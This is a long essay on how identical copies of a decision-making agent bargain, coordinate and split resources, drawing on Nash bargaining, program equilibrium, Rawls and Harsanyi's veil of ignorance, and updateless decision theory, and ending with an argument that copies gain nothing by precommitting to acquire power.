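One of their examples has two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. Both taxis get a payoff of 2 if they take different groups and 1 if they go the same way. The best shared policy is for each to toss a fair coin, which yields 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because either destination yields an average of 1.5 when the other taxi tosses a coin. A plan that assigned the taxis different groups would yield 2.

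So copies that can't tell themselves apart may do worse than they could even when they have no conflict of interest. Emmons and colleagues generated random common-payoff games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared policy they found involved randomising in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size of the game. They proved that in games where the randomising matters, as it does for the taxis, the players could improve on such a policy through small changes that differed from player to player.

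Sometimes, though, copies shouldn't attempt the better plan. In another of the paper's examples, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and otherwise nothing. If each robot randomised independently between *b* and *c*, it would do best to choose *b* a tenth of the time. Exactly one robot would then choose *b* in only 39 per cent of attempts (a reconstructed figure), so identical robots should choose *a* instead.

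### When the roles differ

The copies that wake with 80 and 20 units needn't make equal demands, since their shared policy can set a different demand for each role. Any policy whose two demands add up to the 100 units in the store is efficient, meaning no other policy gives one role more without giving the other less. Demands of 50 and 50, 90 and 10, and 10 and 90 are all efficient, and the reasoning that led identical copies to equal demands gives no basis for choosing among them.

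The link between copies' choices still helps them avoid incompatible demands. Two strangers might each follow a reasonable policy, ask for 60 and 50, and get nothing. Exact copies that have settled on one policy for both roles will make compatible demands. But they first have to settle on one, and decision theorists have had little success in working out how.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. Each agent's choice therefore depends on how the other's choice depends on it, and so on without end. When the agents and their situations are alike, each can end this regress by expecting the other to reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky had no general method for agents facing different choices, and in *Timeless Decision Theory* he listed this among the problems he couldn't solve.

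Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* likewise reports that nobody has proved a unique solution for two logical agents in the ultimatum game, where one proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The case is easier if only the responder is a logical agent. It can adopt a policy of rejecting anything below $9, and a causal proposer who knows this will offer $9, since keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing. The responder profits because the proposer treats its policy as fixed and adapts to it, which a logical proposer might not do.

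### Two rules for choosing a bargain

Economists have proposed formal rules for picking out one bargain. They start from the set of payoff pairs the parties could reach by agreement and the disagreement point, here written (d₁, d₂). The *Nash bargaining solution* is the reachable pair (x₁, x₂) that leaves neither party below its disagreement payoff and makes this product largest:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

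Each bracket is one party's gain from agreeing. The rule is also John Nash's, but it is separate from his idea of equilibrium. If value is proportional to units and the richer copy takes *r* from the store, the gains are *r* and 100 − *r*, and their product is largest when *r* is 50. The copies end up with 130 and 70 units. The richer copy's initial 80 units don't affect how the store is split, because it keeps them with or without an agreement.

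Part of the case for Nash's rule is that it is the only rule that satisfies all of a set of modest-looking conditions, which Treutlein (2023) sets out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise between similar agents that can't communicate. Nobody should lose by agreeing, and no available gain should go to waste. Rescaling one party's utility numbers shouldn't change the bargain, and swapping the parties' names should only swap their payoffs. Finally, removing options the parties weren't going to choose shouldn't change their choice, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

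The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives up that condition. It starts from each party's ideal payoff, U₁ or U₂, which is the most that the party could get from any agreement. The parties then choose the efficient outcome at which their gains are in the same proportion as their ideal gains:

(x₁ − d₁) / (x₂ − d₂) = (U₁ − d₁) / (U₂ − d₂)

In the store case, each copy could gain at most 100, so this rule also gives each 50. If we change the case so that the poorer copy's machine has room for only 50 more units, the Nash solution is still 50 each, because the lack of space rules out only bargains that the copies weren't going to choose. But the richer copy could still gain up to 100 and the poorer now only 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the store in that ratio, giving about 67 units to the richer copy and 33 to the poorer. The rule is based on the idea that a party should not end up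 with less when its best prospects improve and the other's stay the same.

Treutlein prefers Nash's rule for agents that have to guess which rule the others will use. Its conditions are less contrived when there are more than two parties, and it also emerges from a model of haggling in which the parties take turns making offers and talks may break down after each offer. As the risk of breakdown approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Treutlein concedes that the rule may be popular partly because it was published first and by someone famous.

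Exact copies don't have to guess which rule the other will use, because both will apply whichever rule their procedure selects. It therefore matters much less to them whether strangers could easily find the same rule. Agents that are only roughly alike may select different rules and make incompatible demands.

Copies can also choose a bargain by maximising a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, which can give a different result. Treutlein shows that when the range of possible trade-offs is smooth, separate agents can be sure of an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. Copies that share one set of weights meet this requirement. But weights chosen without regard to the disagreement point can leave a party worse off than if nobody had compromised.

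One popular way to choose a compromise is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, and then add them up. In Treutlein's two-player example, this method selects an outcome worth −1 to one player and 3 to the other, although each would get 0 without a compromise. He rejects the method because he thinks everyone should expect to gain from a compromise. But a copy with an equal chance of being either player would expect to gain 1.

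### How power enters

Under Nash's rule, then, a party's wealth gives it no advantage by itself. What counts is how it would fare if the talks failed, compared with the other party. When value is proportional to units and the parties have a total of *S* to divide, counting their own holdings, the first party ends up with

x₁ = (S + d₁ − d₂) / 2

The formula follows from setting the two gains equal, and the examples here are reconstructions. Suppose the richer copy could force the store open by itself, saving 40 units for itself and ruining the rest. Its disagreement payoff rises from 80 to 120, and *S* is 200, so it ends up with 150 units, taking 70 from the store. Being able to force the store open is worth 20 units to the richer copy, even though it never does so.

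Suppose instead that the richer copy can commit to destroying the poorer copy's 20 units if the two fail to agree. The disagreement point becomes 80 and 0, and the richer copy ends up with 140, leaving the other with 60 instead of 70. Under the formula, destroying one unit of the other party's fallback raises a party's share by as much as adding one unit to its own fallback. If a coercive threat is to have no effect on the bargain, something other than the formula has to keep it out of the disagreement point.

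Nash's 1953 bargaining theory allows threats. Each party first chooses what it will do if they don't agree, and the parties then apply his bargaining rule from the payoffs those choices produce, called the threat point. Treutlein gives an example in which two players would get 3 each at the Nash equilibrium, without any agreement. The second player can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6, which moves the disagreement point from (3, 3) to (−3, 2). The rule then gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first player does worse than if they had never bargained. Applied from the equilibrium instead, the same rule gives them 4 each (a reconstructed figure).

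Treutlein doubts that the threat point is the right place to start. Using it requires that a party can commit itself to an act it wouldn't want to carry out, which people often can't do credibly. He also thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so they shouldn't measure their gains from an outcome the other party has merely threatened. This seems right but incomplete, because it needs an account of what would have happened by default. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they try to separate threats from offers.

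### More than two copies

With three or more parties, some may prefer a smaller deal among themselves. In one of Treutlein's cases, three players get 3 each by acting alone, while the first two can get 5 each by working together. Those two can also help the third considerably, but it can do very little for them. The Nash solution gives 4.33 to each of the first two and 5.67 to the third, so the player with the least to contribute gains the most, and the first two would do better to leave and work together. If they were copies in matching roles, each could infer that the other saw the same advantage in leaving, so being copies would help them leave together. An agreement that gave the three players 5, 5 and 3 would be stable, because no group could make all its members better off by leaving.

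Some problems have no stable agreement. Yudkowsky's post describes one that the economist Robin Hanson put to him, in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four who were left out an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new group gain, but another group can outbid them in the same way, and so on without end. Ten copies in identical positions avoid this because none of them can specify which six should form the group, so only the equal split remains. If the copies are numbered, they can name six, and the same instability returns unless their shared policy also settles how to respond to an offer to regroup.

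### Programs that read each other

In the cases so far, agents without a shared signal have needed linked choices to do better than a Nash equilibrium. Agents that can read each other's code have another way. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who submit programs to a shared computer instead of choosing actions themselves. Each program can read the text of the others before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

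When both players submit this program, the texts match and both programs cooperate. With the payoffs of the twin's dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000. A player who submits anything else causes the other program to defect and gets at most $1,000, so neither has a reason to change. Such a pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same definition and calls the setting an open-source game. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the matching program to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

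The reasoning is entirely causal, since changing one player's text changes what the other program does. A causal agent that can submit such a program will therefore cooperate. The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes this point against the view that cooperation between AI systems depends on their rejecting causal decision theory. A causal agent will defect if it can only cooperate or defect unconditionally, but many real situations allow other options.

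The same device works in Chicken (again a reconstruction). The program goes straight with probability 1/4 if the other program is identical, and always goes straight otherwise. Two such programs get 2.25 each on average. A player who submits a different program faces an opponent who never swerves, and can get at most 1. So causal agents who read each other's code can reach the same result as linked copies with independent coins, although that result is not an equilibrium of the original game.

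Tennenholtz's general theorem covers any number of players. The others can hold each player down to a certain payoff, however well that player responds. By the theorem, any outcome the players' strategies can produce can be reached in program equilibrium if it gives each player at least that payoff. Every player submits the same program, which contains everyone's part and a punishment for anyone whose text differs. The program looks up its own player number to see which part to play, so it can act differently in different roles, just as a single policy can.

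Program equilibrium doesn't settle who gets what, because it allows so many outcomes. In the demand game, either player can leave the other with nothing by demanding all 10 units, so every division of the 10 is a program equilibrium. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem such as the prisoner's dilemma, the parties agree on a better outcome and only need a way to secure it, which a conditional program provides. In a bargaining problem such as Chicken, they disagree about which good outcome to secure, and reading each other's code doesn't remove that disagreement.

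Matching by text is also brittle, since one extra space in a program would make the other defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes two ways to avoid this. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, and Arbital notes that they can do so even if their texts differ. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain more by defecting. A refinement called PrudentBot defects against that program but cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

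The other approach uses simulation. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the nested runs cooperates outright and each run above it copies that move. If ε is 1 per cent, this takes 100 runs on average (a reconstructed figure). With three players, each run may have to start two more, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

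Two copies can easily submit the same program text, since each will write what the other writes, but Tennenholtz's result doesn't explain how two strangers would do so. The copies still need time to write a program and a chance to read each other's before acting. Without these, the causal argument no longer applies. In an example on Arbital, an agent learns FairBot's move before making its own. Causal and evidential agents both defect, because their own choice can't change that move or give them more evidence about it. A logical agent cooperates, reasoning that FairBot's move depended on what the agent's own procedure would output. Two copies that wake in separate rooms don't know each other's moves and have no code to read. Unless they have a coin that both can see, they will get 2.25 in Chicken only if they treat their choices as linked.

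## The veil of ignorance between copies

The copies with 80 and 20 units still need a way to choose among the many efficient divisions of the store. Political philosophers have studied a similar choice, in which people pick the rules of their society before they know their place in it. The best-known version is from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### Rawls and Harsanyi

Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles for their society in what he called the *original position*. A *veil of ignorance* hides from them how rich, talented or well placed they are, and what they want from life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as "mutually disinterested". Each tries to do well for itself and those it cares about, and has no wish to help or harm the others. They end up impartial anyway, because none can tailor a principle to its own position.

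Rawls thought the parties would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities for everyone. For income and wealth, they would adopt the *difference principle*, judging an arrangement by how well off it leaves the people who have least.

The economist John Harsanyi had used the same kind of thought experiment in the 1950s, before Rawls, and reached a different conclusion. He restated his version in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975), a review of Rawls's book. A chooser assumes that she has the same chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the *n* people in a society, and she maximises her expected utility. Her expected utility is then (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, the society's average utility, so she picks the society with the highest average.

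An invented case separates the two views. One arrangement gives each of two people a payoff of 6. Another gives one of them 14 and the other 5. The averages are 6 and 9.5, so Harsanyi takes the second arrangement. The worse-off person gets 6 under the first and 5 under the second, so Rawls takes the first. If the second arrangement gave 14 and 7 instead, both would choose it, because the difference principle allows inequality that benefits whoever has least. (Rawls measured shares in income, wealth and other all-purpose goods, and Harsanyi measured utility. The example treats the payoffs as both.)

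### Whether to use probabilities behind the veil

Rawls accepted that if the parties used probabilities, they should treat every position as equally likely. But he thought they shouldn't use probabilities that rest on no evidence. He proposed that they follow *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

Rawls thought this rule made sense when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, when the cautious option is good enough that they care relatively little about doing better, and when the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. He later relied mostly on the last two conditions. He did not recommend the rule for ordinary life, but the parties in the original position choose once, permanently, and their choice shapes everything they can do afterwards. The Stanford entry compares their caution to buying insurance, which is sensible even for someone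 who likes taking risks.

Under these conditions, the case for maximin in the two-person example depends on what a payoff of 5 represents. Caution seems reasonable if it means losing the freedom to practise one's religion, but the third condition fails if it means an income slightly smaller than a payoff of 6 would provide. Rawls used the maximin argument mainly to defend basic liberties and a guaranteed minimum income, and he needed other arguments for the difference principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the maximin standard of fair distribution and the maximin rule for uncertain choices "two very different things".

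One of those other arguments appeals to reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls's later defence uses an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark. Compared with 6 each, the arrangement that pays 14 and 5 benefits one person at the other's expense, while the one that pays 14 and 7 benefits both. This argument needs no view about probabilities, but it requires the moral premise that equality is the right starting point.

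Harsanyi attacked maximin with everyday examples. Someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only if she flies. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York, however small the risk. He also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if she loses. Picking the first bet means acting as if her chance of winning were at least one half, and picking the second means acting as if it were at most one half.

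In the same way, Harsanyi argued, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain. In the two-person example, if *p* is the chance of being the worse-off person, the unequal arrangement is worth 5p + 14(1 − p) = 14 − 9p, which is less than 6 only if *p* is above 8/9. (This threshold is a reconstruction.) Harsanyi saw no reason to put the chance that high when there are only two positions.

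The Stanford entry replies that such examples show only that maximin is usually irrational, since people can normally recover from a bad choice, but the parties in the original position cannot. This reply works better against the Chicago example than against the election bet, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can try again.

*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* argues that even parties who had no probabilities to work with could sometimes see that the difference principle was in no party's interest. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, takes a middle position, in which everyone's interests count but those of the worse off count for more. If the worse-off person's payoff had a weight of ¾, the unequal arrangement would be worth 7.25, still more than 6. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumption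 Buchak shares with Harsanyi, that the parties should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

### How copies come to a similar standpoint

Rawls and Harsanyi both introduced the veil to model a moral judgement. Harsanyi's chooser may know that she is rich, but she judges morally only if she makes a serious effort to disregard it. An updateless agent ends up in a similar position for a different reason.

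Suppose a fair coin decides which of two copies will wake with 80 units, and neither knows the result beforehand. (The derivation that follows is a reconstruction.) A policy leaves the copy in the richer role with *x* units in total and the copy in the poorer role with *y*. If *u* is the utility function the copies share, then from the prior each of them expects

V = ½u(x) + ½u(y)

This is Harsanyi's average for two people, but each copy counts only its own payoff. The second term is there because the copy might wake up poor itself. For any given policy, both copies compute the same number, so they agree on which policy is best, even though they will want different things once they know their roles.

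The copy also can't exempt itself from the policy it chooses. It might like to demand 90 of the store if it wakes rich and resist the same demand if it wakes poor, but the other copy would run the same policy, so whichever woke rich would meet resistance. Armstrong makes the general point that identical agents following identical strategies can't expect to gain at each other's expense.

Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If neither yet knew which country was "mine", they would both have the same reason to prefer one set of rules to another. This extends Armstrong's example, but it fits his result in the coupon case, where the psychologically selfish agent values every outcome exactly as someone who cares about the average would.

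Jean Hampton and David Gauthier objected that Rawls's parties cannot really make a contract. The veil makes them all alike, so they have nothing to bargain with, and their supposed agreement is just one person's rational choice. The Stanford entry answers that some agreements are mutual pledges and involve no bargaining, as when members found a religious or political association. Copies of one agent don't need that answer, because the objection simply describes their situation, in which one decision procedure chooses for all of them.

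Harsanyi's method is also easier to apply to copies. To compare two societies, his chooser has to imagine having another person's tastes and income, so she judges a diet of fish by how much that person likes fish. Harsanyi argued that such comparisons make sense because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, though he admitted that people often get the comparisons wrong. Rawls doubted such comparisons. Two copies already have the same utility function, so each can work out what a given number of units would be worth to the other from what it would be worth to itself.

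### Why the outlook is only quasi-Rawlsian

The agent judges a policy as if it might occupy any copy's role. This resembles Rawls's way of judging, but the two differ in most other respects, so the word *quasi-Rawlsian* fits.

An updateless copy maximizes expected value across the roles it might have, so it will accept a worse result in one role for a large enough gain in the other. Like Harsanyi, it would choose 14 in one role and 5 in the other over 6 in both. The copy can still be cautious, but only if its utility function makes it so.

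The copies' veil of ignorance is much thinner than Rawls's. Rawls hid the parties' desires as well as their positions so that they could criticise existing desires, including prejudiced ones. The copies know what they want, how many units there are, and how the coin works, and are ignorant only of their roles.

Rawls's principles cover everyone in a society, whereas a copy's reasoning covers only parties that run its procedure. Suppose a stranger with a different procedure owns another 20 units. The copy knows it will never be the stranger, so the stranger's holdings affect V only where they affect what the copies get. The argument so far doesn't show that a copy should treat a stranger fairly.

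Harsanyi interpreted his equal chances in two ways, as the principle that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to think one likelier than another, and as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. The copies' weights in V come from the prior, and they are equal because the coin is fair. If the coin favoured one of the machines, and both copies knew in advance which machine they would run on, one copy would give the richer role a weight of more than one half and the other would give it less, so they would disagree about policies before they woke.

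It is also unclear how far a prior can cover roles that might go unfilled. In Armstrong's coupon case, Sleeping Beauty might never have existed, and he doubts that a veil of ignorance can hide from someone whether she exists. *Acausal trade*, a forum post on how agents that never meet might cooperate, describes such a veil. A disembodied representative of each utility function negotiates before the universe begins and before anyone knows which agents will exist. Two copies that certainly both exist don't need a veil that hides whether they exist.

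Some recent work starts instead with a social contract and changes how the parties reason. In a 2025 article on justice between generations, Mogensen supposes that the parties behind the veil choose as evidential agents do. They pick the principle that it would be the best news to learn they had chosen, and do not think of their choice as causing anything. Mogensen uses this to address the difficulty social contract theories have with duties to other generations.

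### What the utility function does to equal division

Since the copy takes an expected value, it may or may not favour equal shares. Suppose two copies that own nothing else have to divide 100 units, with an equal chance of each role. The table compares an equal split with a 90/10 split for three utility functions. (The figures are a reconstruction.)

| Value of *x* units to a copy | Average under 50/50 | Average under 90/10 | Better policy |
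|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 7.07 | 6.32 | 50/50 |
| x | 50 | 50 | neither |
| x² | 2,500 | 4,100 | 90/10 |

When a copy's utility is the square root of its units, each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before, as with money for most people. Moving from 50 units to 90 raises the copy's utility by 2.42, while moving from 50 to 10 lowers it by 3.91. An equal chance of 90 or 10 is worth only as much to it as a certain 40, so it prefers the equal split, which gives it 50.

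If utility is proportional to units, the copy doesn't care how the units are divided. It does care whether any are lost, and a policy that risks leaving the store locked has a lower average. If utility is the square of the number of units, each extra unit is worth more than the last. The copy then prefers an equal chance of 90 or 10 units to 64 units for certain, and it likes a 100/0 split best.

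A copy with the squared function needn't be reckless. Rawls objected that such utility functions measure only how people feel about gambling, and that these feelings have no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that the functions measure how much people's goals matter to them. His example is a man who pays $5 for a 1/1,000 chance of $1,000. The odds are poor, but he may need a large sum badly and hardly miss a small one. Similarly, a copy may have a project that achieves little unless it is large, such as a factory or a telescope. From behind the veil, it would prefer one copy to be able to build it properly.

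The same functions lead to very different policies in the opening case, where the copies begin with 80 and 20 units and the store holds another 100. The best policy under the square root gives 20 units from the store to the richer copy and 80 to the poorer, so each ends with 100 and the average utility is 10. Splitting the store evenly would leave them with 130 and 70, for an average of 9.88. The best policy under the squared function gives the whole store to the richer copy. The holdings are then 180 and 20, and the average utility is 16,400, compared with 10,000 if both end with 100.

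Copies can agree from behind the veil to let the strong take everything, and the poorer copy would then be following a policy it had good reason to choose in advance. Rawls's parties would never agree to that, because a minimum of 20 is worse than a minimum of 100 under any increasing utility function.

Changing the weights can have as much effect as changing the function. Return to the two copies that own nothing else, with square-root utility, and let λ be the weight on the role that gets *x* of the 100 units. The value λ√x + (1 − λ)√(100 − x) is largest when

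x / (100 − x) = (λ / (1 − λ))²

With equal weights, this gives 50 units to each role. With a weight of ¾ on the stronger role, the right-hand side is 3², so the best split gives the stronger role 90 units and the weaker role 10. A copy that dislikes inequality when it is equally likely to be strong or weak will therefore choose 90/10 if its prior makes the stronger role three times as likely.

### From counterfactual mugging to the rich and the poor

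An informal argument applies this reasoning to people. It begins with counterfactual mugging, in which an agent pays a predictor after losing a coin toss because paying was the better policy before the toss. In the human version, a poor woman tells a rich man that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that decision, she says, she resolved to help him if she turned out rich and he poor, provided she predicted that he would do the same for her. The question is whether he will help her now that he is the rich one.

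Someone who pays in counterfactual mugging has a similar reason to help here. But the person who proposed the argument admitted that the poor person may be unable to predict what the rich one would have done, and that she may not have resolved to help before she knew she was poor. Both complications are serious for two ordinary people. The rich man can reasonably doubt that she would have helped him, since people often discover such principles when they would benefit from them.

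Copies don't need special powers of prediction, because each can tell what the other would have done if their positions were reversed by asking what it would do itself. If they are updateless, it also doesn't matter that neither committed in advance, because they follow the policy they would have chosen then.

The two cases also differ in their payoffs. In counterfactual mugging, the agent risks $100 to win $10,000, so paying looks good from the prior even if a dollar is always worth the same to her. A gift from a rich copy to a poor one only moves units around. If a copy with 80 units can give 30 to a copy with 20, the policies of giving and of keeping everything are both worth 50 from the prior when utility is proportional to units. With square-root utility, giving is worth 7.07 and keeping 6.71. (The figures are again a reconstruction.) The step from mugging to charity therefore needs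 a premise that is not part of decision theory, namely that the poor get more utility out of a unit than the rich do, which is usually true of people and money.

### Gauthier's bargainers keep their power

Gauthier, one of the critics who saw no contract in Rawls's original position, also hoped to derive morality from rational self-interest, but without a veil. His bargainers know who they are, what they own and what they can do, and bargain on that basis. He recommended that people become *constrained maximisers*, who pursue their own interests but keep to a fair bargain with others disposed to do the same. He argued that this serves their interests better, because others can often tell who would cheat and will refuse to deal with them.

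In *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, Koons (1994) writes that Gauthier defined justice as the division of the gains from cooperation that maximizes the smallest relative benefit. Gauthier measured these gains against a baseline without coercion. His Lockean proviso forbids making others worse off than they would have been without the interaction, unless this is necessary to avoid a loss to oneself. A bargainer therefore keeps its wealth and talents but gains no advantage from threats.

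For two copies, the difference is easiest to see in the variant where the richer copy can force the store open alone and secure 120 units, while the poorer copy has 20. Suppose the proviso allows this, since the poorer copy keeps what it has. If utility is proportional to units, either copy could gain at most 60 from an agreement. Gauthier's rule therefore divides the gains equally, leaving the copies with 150 and 50, as Nash's rule did.

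Behind the veil, a copy gets no larger share just because it can force the store open. Copies with square-root utility would still choose 100 each, with an average utility of 10, over a split of 150 and 50, with an average of 9.66. A copy with nothing to offer in a bargain would still count, since the agent might have been that copy. Under Gauthier's approach, by contrast, a party has no claim under the bargain if nobody can profit from dealing with it.

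Gauthier's account is more realistic, since real bargainers do know their own strength. But he too relies on an agreement that nobody made, and it isn't obvious why a self-interested person should honour terms they only would have reached. If an eccentric had offered you a fortune to become someone who stands on a chair whenever anybody sneezes, it might have been wise to accept, but that gives you no reason to climb on a chair now. Both Gauthier and the updateless theorist have to explain why the hypothetical choice they rely on matters when so many others do not.

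Binmore's *Gauthier and Nash* defends a version of Rawls's egalitarian result for agents constrained only by rational self-interest. Binmore keeps orthodox decision theory, which Rawls had rejected for the original position, and works from Harsanyi's formulation. An argument from copies has the same aim, but it derives the veil of ignorance from how the agent chooses.

### Why the strong copy should keep to the policy

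In this variant, a copy that wakes in the richer role can object to the policy. It knows that it has 80 units and could have 120 by forcing the store, but under the policy it must settle for 100. It might accept that the policy looked best before the coin toss and still ask why that should matter now that it knows it is the richer copy.

Insurance is a partial comparison. A householder can't reclaim her premiums because her house never burned down. But she signed a contract that the insurer can enforce, while the copy signed nothing. Its link to the other copy doesn't give it a reason to keep to a bargain either, because the other has woken with 20 units and faces a different choice.

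Rawls dealt with a similar difficulty by assuming that his parties have a sense of justice and requiring them to choose only principles they could willingly follow afterwards. He thought this counted against maximising average utility, because the people who lost out could not sincerely accept it. An updateless copy needs no sense of justice to stick to the policy, because it never asks what is best for a copy with 80 units.

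The argument for choosing this way is that it gives higher expected utility under the prior. With square-root utility, settling for 100 has an expected utility of 10. Forcing the store when rich leaves the copies with 120 and 20, for an expected utility of 7.71. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that an agent that acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act gets the same results as if it had precommitted, but must stop conditioning on its observations to do so.

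The strong copy objects that it should condition on what it has seen. So the reply works only if a policy's value, judged from the prior, still gives the copy a reason to act after it has learned its role. Anyone who agrees with Schwarz that an agent should start from its actual situation will deny this. The reply may persuade an original that is about to be copied, but it doesn't show that a copy is mistaken if it already updates and knows it is strong.

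The argument also assumes that the agent's prior leaves its role uncertain. This is natural when a coin toss after the copying assigns the roles, because neither role was certain before the toss. It is less natural for an agent that has always been strong, which would have to reason from a prior it never held. If it instead used a prior that made it certain of the stronger role, the weaker role would have no weight, and the best policy would be to take as much as it could get.

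## Why precommitting to take power defeats itself

A copy that has always been strong can refuse to reason from a prior on which it might have been weak. But a party usually has to acquire power, often at some sacrifice, before it decides whether to use it. The argument that copies of one agent should hold back at both stages has several premises, some much more likely to be true than others.

### The argument in steps

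No source sets out the argument in full. The version here is a reconstruction, as are the numerical models that follow and all figures calculated from them.

1. The parties run the same decision procedure, and each knows that they do.
2. Each party cares about its own share and is indifferent to the others'.
3. A reason that moves one party to commit itself to gaining power moves every party in the same situation.
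4. Power is relative, so having it helps a party only if others have less of it.
5. Getting power, or using it to coerce, wastes something.

Before the copies know their roles, they should expect to get less from a policy of committing early to gain power than from one of holding back.

This case assumes that both agents use the same decision procedure and that each cares only about itself, which isn't true of most pairs of agents. If the agents only partly resemble each other, one may commit to taking power while the other doesn't. If they have a common goal, neither gains by taking from the other.

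If one copy finds a good argument for committing, every other copy will find it too, provided the argument uses only what all the copies know. "Whoever commits first wins" meets this condition, but "I have 80 units and the other has 20" doesn't, because it is true of only one copy. These two kinds of argument need separate models, one in which the copies choose in identical positions and one in which they already have different roles.

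### Paying for power

Two copies are about to divide 10 units. If they are equally powerful, each gets 5. Before the division, each can spend 2 units on power without seeing what the other does. If only one spends, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both spend, they are equally powerful again and get 5 each. Each copy's net payoff is its share minus what it spent.

| | Other copy refrains | Other copy spends |
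|---|---|---|
| **This copy refrains** | this copy 5; other 5 | this copy 2; other 6 |
| **This copy spends** | this copy 6; other 2 | this copy 3; other 3 |

Nash's bargaining rule can produce the 8/2 split because each party's share depends on the difference between their disagreement payoffs, which are what they get if the talks fail. Suppose each copy's disagreement payoff is 3 units, and power adds 3 to its owner's and subtracts 3 from the other's. If only one copy has power, the disagreement payoffs are 6 and 0, so that copy gets (10 + 6 − 0)/2 = 8. If both have power, the gains and losses cancel, and each disagreement payoff is 3 again.

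A causal agent spends, because spending brings it 6 instead of 5 if the other agent refrains, and 3 instead of 2 if the other spends. Two causal agents therefore end up with 3 each, having spent 4 units between them on an even split they could have had without spending anything.

Copies that can't randomise will either both spend or both refrain, so neither can get a payoff of 6 or 2. They refrain because each gets 5 if both refrain and 3 if both spend. They don't need to be updateless, since neither has learned anything the other hasn't. Each only needs to treat the other's choice as linked to its own.

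In Chicken, copies did better by randomising, so it is worth checking whether they would here. If their shared policy is to spend with probability *q*, and their coins are independent, each expects

V(q) = 5(1 − q)² + (6 + 2)q(1 − q) + 3q² = 5 − 2q

This is largest when *q* is zero. Randomising helps in Chicken because the drivers' total payoff is larger when they act differently. Here the copies always divide the same 10 units, so on average each gets half, minus whatever it spent.

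A larger advantage from power doesn't change this. Suppose power costs *c* and gives its owner *g* extra units when the other agent has none. A causal agent spends whenever *g* is greater than *c*. Copies that both spend lose *c* each, however large *g* is. If being the only one with power secured all 10 units, the causal agent would have much more reason to spend, but the copies would still be choosing between 5 units each if neither spends and 3 each if both do.

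The result depends on timing. Suppose one copy wakes an hour earlier, and the other can see what it did. If the first copy refrains, an evidential agent that wakes second will spend, because it already knows the first copy's choice and gets 6 by spending but only 5 by refraining. The first copy can foresee that the second will spend whatever it does, leaving it with 2 if it refrains and 3 if it spends. So both spend, although both would have refrained if they had chosen at the same time.

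An updateless agent avoids this by choosing one policy for both positions. A copy that wakes first refrains, and a copy that wakes second refrains if the first did and spends otherwise. Each copy then gets 5. So the link between the copies' decisions is enough to produce restraint only when they choose without seeing each other's moves, but agents that race to commit usually hope the others will see their commitments.

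The argument also assumes that power is relative, and it gives copies a reason not to acquire power only when the losses fall on copies. If the 2 units bought a generator that produced 3 units for its owner and took nothing from anyone, both copies should buy one, and each would end up with 6. The arithmetic is the same if each copy buys a weapon and uses it to take 3 units from a stranger who runs a different procedure.

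Copies can still gain from other kinds of precommitment. Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in a desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she is going to pay him once they reach town. Suppose a coin decides which of two copies is the traveller and which is the driver. Before the copies learn their roles, each is as likely to pay as to be paid, so the expected payments cancel and each copy gains its share of the rescue's value. If the copies would refuse to pay once safe, the driver knows that the traveller would refuse, and drives on. Committing to pay therefore makes the rescue possible, whereas a commitment to take power only transfers value between copies and may destroy some of it.

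### Using power already held

Now suppose that one copy has power without using any resources to get it. Two copies each hold 5 units. After the copying, a fair coin flip decides which one is strong, and the strong copy can take 3 units from the weak one. If it does, 1 of the 3 units is destroyed, so the strong copy ends up with 7 and the weak copy with 2.

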